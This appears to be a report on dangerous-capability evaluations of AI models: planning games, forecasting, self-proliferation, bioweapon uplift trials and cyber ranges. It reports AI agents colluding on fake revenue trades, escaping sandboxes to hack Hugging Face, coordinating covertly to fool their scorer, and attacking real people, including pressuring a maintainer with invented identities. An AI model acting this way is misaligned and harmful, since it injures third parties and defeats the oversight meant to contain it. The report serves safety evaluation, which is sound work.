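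Sonnet 5.5 won partly by bargaining harder. It offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, compared with 2–9% for the other models. The farmers rejected more of its offers but then lowered their prices, and it paid about $4 a kilogram while other models paid $5–7. Sugiura and colleagues note that much of this profit came at the farmers' expense rather than from creating more value.

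In a second experiment, a model changed its plan to get around an obstacle. The researchers told both roasters that they would lose their jobs if they missed a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at a hugely inflated price, so that both could record the revenue. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival firm, the two copies made such a trade in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

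The researchers then set a profit target and used an accounting rule that wrote down overpriced stock at the end. Inflated trades became rare, but the two copies of GPT-6 Astra stopped selling their specialty coffee to shops and instead sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed. In the revenue experiment, a one-sentence warning about audits or fraud stopped the inflated trades, so the models' conduct was easy to change. That is reassuring about how the models tend to behave, but they can still find such schemes.

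The main weakness of these games is that the result depends on the opponents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran all the other firms in the main experiment, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each model bargains with Sonnet in particular, and human opponents might be easier or harder to fool.

A developer could adapt the design to test political influence. For example, a model might start with two seats in an invented parliament and have to pass a harmless bill about park benches. People and AI models would play the other members, and one party would try to block the bill. Testers could see whether the model finds the members whose votes matter, and what it does when an ally changes sides. Persuasion tests measure only the conversations, which are one part of political influence.

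### Forecasting contests

A planner has to predict what will happen. In a forecasting contest, a model gives probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

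These contests need many questions and can take a long time. Suppose that one model correctly assigns a 70% probability to events that happen 70% of the time, while another assigns them 60%. Their average scores would be 0.21 and 0.22, and testers would need more than 300 independent questions to clearly distinguish that difference from chance. Questions about events a year away also take a year to settle, which is too slow for a decision about releasing a model. Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but the outcomes may be in the model's training data, or the model may find them in a search.

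An excellent forecaster may still be unable to act on its forecasts. A planner mostly needs to compare the likely results of its own possible actions, while forecasting contests usually cover events outside the forecaster's control.

CEO-Bench comes closer to testing what a planner needs, because each week the model predicts its own company's cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that did badly in the simulation. This suggests that forecasting and planning improve together, but a model can also make its cash forecast come true by doing very little.

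### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions, so the model has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test's makers first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The score depends on whether the model solves the game and how many actions it needs compared with people.

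When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard set-up | Other set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | – |

The first two standard scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the November scores from Zvi Mowshowitz's posts on the two releases. The 99.95% for Opus 5 comes from *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* by Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for AI agents.

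Much of the difference between the columns comes from how the two set-ups handle memory. In the standard set-up, a model can save notes and carry them forward. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low because this set-up discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's set-up keeps the reasoning and summarises older material. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard set-up.

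The standard scores are better for comparing companies' models, but a developer checking for danger should pay more attention to the other column, because users and attackers will give a model the best memory they can. Developers who judged GPT-6 Astra only by its standard score of 62.7% would have thought it was far from having a skill it already had.

The scoring formula also makes the test a poor early warning. momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the formula penalises performance below the human level quadratically and gives extra weight to the hardest levels, so the score is most informative when a model is already close to human performance. With a squared penalty, a model that solves a level in twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model could therefore learn to solve every game inefficiently while its score stayed near zero.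 The designers chose the formula to discount brute-force attempts, which is sensible for measuring intelligence. To provide early warning, testers should also report how many levels the model solved, regardless of how many actions it took.

GPT-6 Astra solved the levels and, with OpenAI's set-up at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of them. It also invented a compact notation for keeping track of objects and plans. Yet the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. A high score is good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules, but much weaker evidence that it could sustain a plan for months against people who adapt to it.

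### Self-proliferation

RepliBench, AISI's set of 20 evaluations, breaks self-proliferation into stages that include obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, copying the model to another computer and keeping access to that computer. The tasks are simplified versions of these actions, run in controlled environments.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with copying themselves and keeping access. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the stages in sequence and undetected. It had no evidence that models attempted this unprompted. These results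 are more than a year old, so the later stages may now be less of an obstacle.

A model's average score across the stages of a task can hide the stage that most limits it. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages. It completes all four 13% of the time. A model with chances of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% has the same average but completes all four only 6% of the time. If a person completes the second model's weakest stage for it, its chance rises to 32%. Developers should therefore publish a result for each stage and consider who might complete the weakest one for the model. If a model's weights are published, for example, the stage of obtaining them is already complete.

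The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested whether a model could deploy a working copy of itself on other machines. In July 2025 it reported that most models stayed below its yellow line but several reasoning models crossed it.

### Should planning have its own threshold?

Few safety frameworks have a threshold for planning, and developers have some good reasons for this. Planning does no damage without other abilities, so tests of hacking or AI research might catch it. It is also much of what customers want from an AI agent, and a threshold that every useful model crosses would soon be meaningless. The classification of planning is also unsettled. Grey and Segerie list sustained task execution as a dangerous capability but long-term planning as a dangerous propensity, along with power-seeking and scheming.

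Tests of hacking or AI research will detect better planning only if they are long enough to require it. Two models may do equally well on one-hour hacking puzzles even though one is much better at combining twenty such steps into an attack. Political influence is a bigger gap, because a developer that no longer tracks persuasion as a dangerous capability and has no threshold for planning may not test for political influence at all.

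A more practical objection is that a developer can't tell from a warning about planning ability which safeguard to build. A company can filter questions about pathogens, but filtering out planning would make its product useless. Nobody has shown how much harm a model that earned $12 million in CEO-Bench could do, so it would be hard to justify blocking a release because of that result.

These objections are convincing against a capability threshold that would stop a release, but less so against a warning threshold with a milder response. If a model crossed the warning threshold, the developer could repeat its other dangerous-capability tests with longer tasks, limit how long the model works unsupervised inside the company, and monitor those runs more closely. The developer can do this without knowing exactly which harm to expect, and a false alarm would cause relatively little disruption.

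An evaluation can give early warning only if its score rises as models improve, even while they still fail the full task. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would be dangerous if it could complete a 200-step campaign half the time. To do that, it could make uncorrected errors on no more than about 0.35% of steps.

| Unrepaired errors per step | Campaigns completed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 13% |
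| 0.5% | 37% |
| 0.35% | 50% |

At an error rate of 2% per step, 50 runs have a 41% chance of all failing. But if each run stops at its first unrepaired error, those runs would still contain about 2,500 steps and 50 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 30%. A developer could set the warning threshold at an error rate of 1% and see the model approaching it, even if the model had not yet completed a campaign.

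Testers would need to agree on what counts as an error, which is easier for a task like copying files than for one like choosing an ally. They would also need new scenarios for each model, because a model may have memorised a plan that works in a familiar simulation. The scenarios should include opponents who adapt. People should also attempt them with the same information and tools as the model, so that testers can tell whether a model failed because it plans poorly or because the task is impossible.

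## Tests of help with biological and chemical weapons

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes a long series of steps, and a model cannot do most of them itself because a person has to do the laboratory work. Developers therefore need to measure uplift, or how much the model helps that person, which is harder than scoring the model alone.

### Help for novices and help for experts

One of Anthropic's two thresholds for these weapons covers help for novices who would copy a known weapon, and the other covers help for expert teams that might make a new one. Novices mainly lack practical skill, so the model would have to teach them, while experts would need help judging which ideas are likely to work. Help for novices gives many people a small chance of success, while help for experts improves the chances of a few people who could do more damage.

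In both cases, the important measure is uplift, the gain over existing tools. A model that explains a technique no better than a textbook and online videos do provides no uplift, however impressive its explanation.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the term "uplift study" doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity it estimates or even whether AI helped. Uplift can be measured as a relative or an absolute increase, and a result can look large on one measure and small on the other. For example, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold but adds only three successes per 1,000 attempts, while a rise from 20% to 40% is twofold but adds 200.

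Many trials report an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model multiplies the odds by 4.7, a 1% chance of success rises to about 4.5%, and a 50% chance rises to about 82%. An odds ratio therefore means little without the comparison group's success rate.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

The cheapest tests to run are sets of questions. AISI has private sets for chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By 2025 the best models beat the biology experts' score by up to 60%. These questions test whether a model can answer correctly, but not whether a beginner would think to ask them or could use the answers.

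Troubleshooting questions come closer to practical work. They describe a failed experiment, and the model has to work out what went wrong. This often takes knowledge that people learn from colleagues rather than from books. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

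The human score is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question has several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones and no others. If a question has six independent statements, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would get about 22% of questions right, while someone who judges 87% correctly would get about 43%. A model with twice the experts' score may therefore be only moderately better at judging each statement.

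Still, other tests had similar results. Every frontier model that AISI was testing in 2025 beat human experts at troubleshooting. In biology, the experts scored 44% and the best model's score was almost 90% higher than that. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions with photographs, such as pictures of contaminated samples. All these tests end once the model has given its advice, so they don't measure whether a person could understand the advice, notice if it is wrong or carry it out.

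These tests were most useful while models did badly on them. METR (2026) points out that developers could once help rule out danger by showing that a model scored lower than experts. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show how much a model would help somebody in practice.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, as a determined attacker might, and judge whether its help would matter. They can assess abilities that are hard to test with a fixed set of questions, such as recognising a bad idea or improving a plan after criticism. Red-teaming is especially useful for new weapons, because there is no answer key for a weapon that hasn't been made. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with red-teaming, automated tests and two uplift trials.

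Red-teaming results depend heavily on a few people. For Claude Mythos 5.1, only three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. Experts can also misjudge what a novice would gain. They may fill gaps in the model's instructions without noticing, or ignore a bad suggestion that would delay a beginner by weeks. Since nobody carries out the plan, red-teaming cannot show that it would work.

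Outside experts also test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, which measures its safeguards rather than its ability. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models.

### Controlled trials on written tasks

OpenAI published an early controlled trial of uplift in January 2024, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Participants answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and experts marked their answers out of 10. Average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

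Later models helped much more. In AISI's trial, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a laboratory procedure, meaning one that contained all the essential parts. AISI tried some model-written plans in a real laboratory to check the marking, but it did not ask the non-experts to carry out their own.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, which was slightly above the experts' score.

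The virology result is less certain than it looks, because only ten people did the question-based tests. They alternated between working with and without models in a fixed rather than random order. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47 participants, who did coding and longer tasks, to one condition each.

One exception was a long virology task in which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a statistically indistinguishable result. Models may therefore have helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source, but this evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the virology task's instructions.

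In written trials, novices using models were right only about 45% of the time even when they reported being 100% sure. In a laboratory, acting on a wrong answer can waste weeks of work and scarce materials.

### A controlled trial in a laboratory

Before 2026, published trials of hands-on laboratory work had at most about ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All the participants had to work out for themselves how to do a series of tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus, using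 a harmless one.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%). The table compares this result with those of the written trials.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Effect of adding AI to the internet | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers | +0.88 and +0.25 points out of 10 | Not significant |
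| AISI, 2025 | Non-experts | Written plan | Odds of success × 4.7 | 2.8–7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Problems at a computer | Odds of success × 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Chance of success × 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

The last interval is so wide that, if 6.6% of people succeed without a model, anywhere from 1.6% to 17% could succeed with one. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

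Experts had expected much higher success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They forecast that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. The trial makes 27% very unlikely, since four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. But the trial does not rule out the forecast's implication that models would multiply the chance of success by 2.25. The trial is stronger evidence that the work was hard for everyone than that models made no difference.

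Partial progress gave some evidence of uplift. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of the steps, more people with models than without reached them. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. These small gains may still be more useful as an early warning than the final result, because novices should get better at individual steps before many of them can finish the whole sequence.

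Even a laboratory trial leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. They also did none of the steps that follow laboratory work, and had no reason to hide what they were doing.

### Why high scores did not become practical skill

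The problem was partly how novices used the models. Experts who know which details matter write the questions in a virology exam, but a novice may leave out an important detail, fail to notice a wrong answer, or not know what to ask next. Novices lost much of the available help even on a written test. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the best model working alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25.3%.

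Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping a sample clean or noticing when cells look unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models became somewhat less confident that the models were useful, while those without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

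The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with access to the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

It is less clear whether better use of the models would have closed the gap. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a photograph to them, but neither uploading more photographs nor using the models more predicted success at growing cells. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding settles the matter, because people choose how much to use a model. Keen participants may use it more and also work harder, while others may use it more because they are struggling.

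Better models should recommend fewer wrong materials and ask for a photograph when they need one. Manual skill will probably take longer to teach, although Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what a person sees, might help. A developer should therefore not assume that the gap found in 2025 still exists for its newest model.

### Trials take longer than model releases

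The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR, which had a researcher helping to run the trial, counted four new frontier models released while it was under way. Participants got access to the new models, but GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before, so the results mostly describe models from the first half of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 a little over a year after the trial ended.

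A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it cannot run an eight-week trial each time. Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But the trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, whereas companies can repeat a question set on every new model at little cost.

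METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using their results to check how to interpret cheaper tests. This would help, but the evidence would still be old. If each trial took as long as this one, its results would arrive almost eight months after it started, and the data would be about 14 months old by the time the next results arrived. METR accepts such a delay only where the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the company can tighten its safeguards after release, which rules out models with published weights.

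A trial would give a better forecast if it compared an older model with a newer one. METR expects adding another model to be simple once the participants are in place. If the newer model scored 20 points higher on troubleshooting questions but participants using it made only a little more progress in the laboratory, developers would have a rough basis for interpreting the next 20-point rise. The comparison should count the steps participants complete, because there may be too few who finish the whole sequence to show a difference between the models.

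### What developers conclude about current models

Developers have taken precautions without waiting for a trial to prove that novices can succeed. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and run code, as having reached its High level in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May.

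Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This goes further than the results of the laboratory trial, where models did not clearly increase completion even though half the participants came from biological fields. Anthropic's conclusion is still reasonable, because the trial tested much older models, from 2025, and can establish little about a 2026 model. Wrongly concluding that a model is harmless could also do far more harm than adding safeguards it did not need.

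The judgment about experts is less certain. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. It had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In a written trial for Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of their plans was fully workable.

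Expert uplift could matter sooner than novice uplift because experts already have many of the skills that people in the laboratory trial lacked. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with even basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts can also combine a general model with specialised ones. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A test of what a chatbot can teach a beginner would not have detected this capability, because the work required expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening.

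Experts are also a practical concern. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support work on biological weapons. Yet the large laboratory trial studied only novices. METR explains that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. A more manageable next trial could give the same harmless tasks to people with a year or two of laboratory training. They would be more likely than novices to finish the tasks, so a trial of the same size could detect a smaller effect.

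## Tests of cyberattack ability, and keeping the tests contained

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, so testers need no volunteers or laboratory. This also makes the test dangerous, because a model that practises hacking may attack a real company if it finds a way to reach one. Asking a model questions about viruses doesn't carry the same risk, since its answers can't release one. In July 2026, models under test at both OpenAI and AISI went after real targets.

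### Isolated puzzles

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a small practice system. Each puzzle tests a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

In early 2024, models solved just over 10% of the cyber tasks that the UK AI Security Institute rates as apprentice level, meaning suited to someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they solved about half, and one model had completed a task that usually requires more than ten years' experience.

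By May 2026, AISI had almost run out of hard tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that month, covers a test set with six tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt under that limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

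AISI also had to keep revising its estimate of the trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking doubled every eight months, a little under threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and the next two models exceeded that trend too.

A solved puzzle shows that the model has one skill an attacker needs, but not that it could find a target or link several skills together. Some scores may also be too high, since models sometimes cheat on these tests. As with the biology question sets, the best models now do too well on puzzles for the results to help rule out danger.

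### Flaws in real software

Testers can also ask a model to look for flaws in software or systems that people use. Nobody has planted a flaw, so the model has to decide where to look, and there may be nothing to find.

Over two weeks, AISI staff had several frontier models search a test copy of AISI's own research platform for settings that left it open to attack. They found and fixed several real problems. Results like this are stronger evidence of a model's ability than a solved puzzle, because an attacker could have used the same weaknesses.

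Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The attacker also has to reach the vulnerable system, use the flaw to break in and then do something harmful. A defender who tests a model on their own company's system can also give the model information that an outsider would have to discover.

These tests are hard to score because nobody has a complete list of the flaws to be found. If a model reports 40 flaws and experts confirm 10 of them (invented figures), nobody knows how many others it missed. A successful test is also dangerous, because its results contain instructions that a thief could use until the software's makers fix the flaw. Testers therefore need to agree in advance who will see the results and how quickly the makers will be told.

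### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must link many steps into one attack. It comes closest to testing whether a model could run an attack from start to finish. AISI's ranges have become harder during 2026, but models have solved them all.

| Range | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | By May, Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
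| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | By May, Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run |

AISI published the Zero Energy results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. AISI did not deliberately plant a route for the attacker in this range, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. With 12 successes in 12 runs, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 78% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

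That figure applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Someone using the public version against a real company would face obstacles that were missing from the test.

The jump between models is a problem for early warning. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, in July and had also tested GPT-6 Astra by the end of September. A developer that counted only complete solutions, and not the steps completed, would have seen the success rate go from zero to 100% in one generation, with no intermediate score to trigger a warning.

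### What defenders would change

AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alert. A model could therefore succeed despite setting off many alerts, when a single one may be enough to end a real attack. The older ranges also start with the attacker already inside the network.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does, each step has the same chance of alerting the defenders, and any alert ends the attack. In the last column, each attempt costs $50, the estimated cost of the fastest Zero Energy run.

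| Chance of an alert at each step | Attacks that finish unnoticed | Average cost per unnoticed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | $95 |
| 5% | 19% | $260 |
| 10% | 3% | $1,460 |

In this example, good detection protects a single company well but does much less to stop a criminal who doesn't care which company the model gets into, because trying thirty networks is still cheap. The real figures could be better or worse. Defenders often miss or ignore alerts, and a model that loses points for every alert might learn to set off fewer of them. But defenders can also share a warning, so that one failed attack protects other companies.

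AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. Until testers have results from such ranges, a model's success mainly shows that organisations with weak monitoring are in danger, which is already a serious warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

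It is also less reassuring than it seems that the models were tested with their safeguards switched off, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, hacking abilities that only safeguarded models have today will be available without safeguards in well under a year. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

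### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testers usually run a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to prevent it from affecting anything outside the test. The Decoder reports that on 9 July 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype started to break out of their sandbox using a previously unknown flaw in real software. They then hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

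Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the board between 7 and 13 July. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work.

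OpenAI's test produced much stronger evidence of hacking ability than any score. It showed that models could find an unknown flaw, use it against a real system and work together, but by then the test had harmed another company.

### AISI's incident

In the incident at AISI later that month, by contrast, the models did not need to escape because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing an old range with a new one and ran seven models 122 times in total.

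In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

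| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs. That rate may not apply elsewhere, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. Agents at OpenAI had also found a way to communicate between separate sandboxes, so testers need to isolate runs from one another as well as from the outside world.

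The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself, so the agents had about three days to act.

AISI identified several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also had not given the agents an instruction to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed one. But neither mistake fully explains what happened, since agents sometimes went beyond the test even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

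In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to keep its attacks within the test.

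These were not the only accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that three Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation environment and hacked outside organisations.

### Why good tests are dangerous

AISI had reasons for the settings that made its incident possible. Real attackers download tools and look things up online, so a model tested without internet access may fail at something it could easily do for a criminal. Filters would also hide part of the model's ability. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

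The elicitation methods that make a low score trustworthy also make an accident more likely. They are fairly safe with a weak model. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

### What containment costs

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Each change makes the tests less realistic in some way.

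The first change is that staff must now justify internet access for each test. Testers can copy common tools into the sandbox beforehand or let the model reach only a few approved sites. However, the model then has only the tools that the testers thought of. If it fails, it might have succeeded with an obscure program that a real attacker would have found quickly.

AISI also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test. But if the monitor wrongly stops one action in 1,000, it will interrupt 39% of 500-action runs that stayed within the rules. Counting those runs as failures would make the model look weaker than it is. Excluding them wouldn't fully solve the problem, because long and inventive attacks are the most likely to trigger the monitor. It would be better to pause the run, let a person check it and then continue.

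The third change is to the tests themselves. AISI now limits in advance what a model could do if it went beyond its task, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. That check is hard to do on ranges like Zero Energy, which are more realistic because they have no planted route. Telling a model not to deceive anyone also makes a test less realistic, since criminals often get in by deceiving an employee. Testers can put simulated employees in the range, but these may be easier or harder to fool than people.

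The safest design is to simulate the whole environment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used language models to do this, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real computer. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Such simulations are useful for evaluating alignment but provide little evidence about capability, because an attack that works on a simulated server might fail on a real one.

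### Several barriers instead of one

The companies made similar changes. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused its cyber tests and resumed them with several independent controls, including clear instructions about the limits of a test, checks that the sandbox is isolated, and a system that can end a run before the model takes a forbidden action.

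Several controls help most if they fail for different reasons. If each of three controls fails in 10% of escape attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail in only 0.1%. But if all three depend on the same vulnerable server, a model that takes over that server may get past all of them. OpenAI seems to have considered this problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's measures included removing shared services that might be vulnerable, strengthening isolation and tightening limits on network access.

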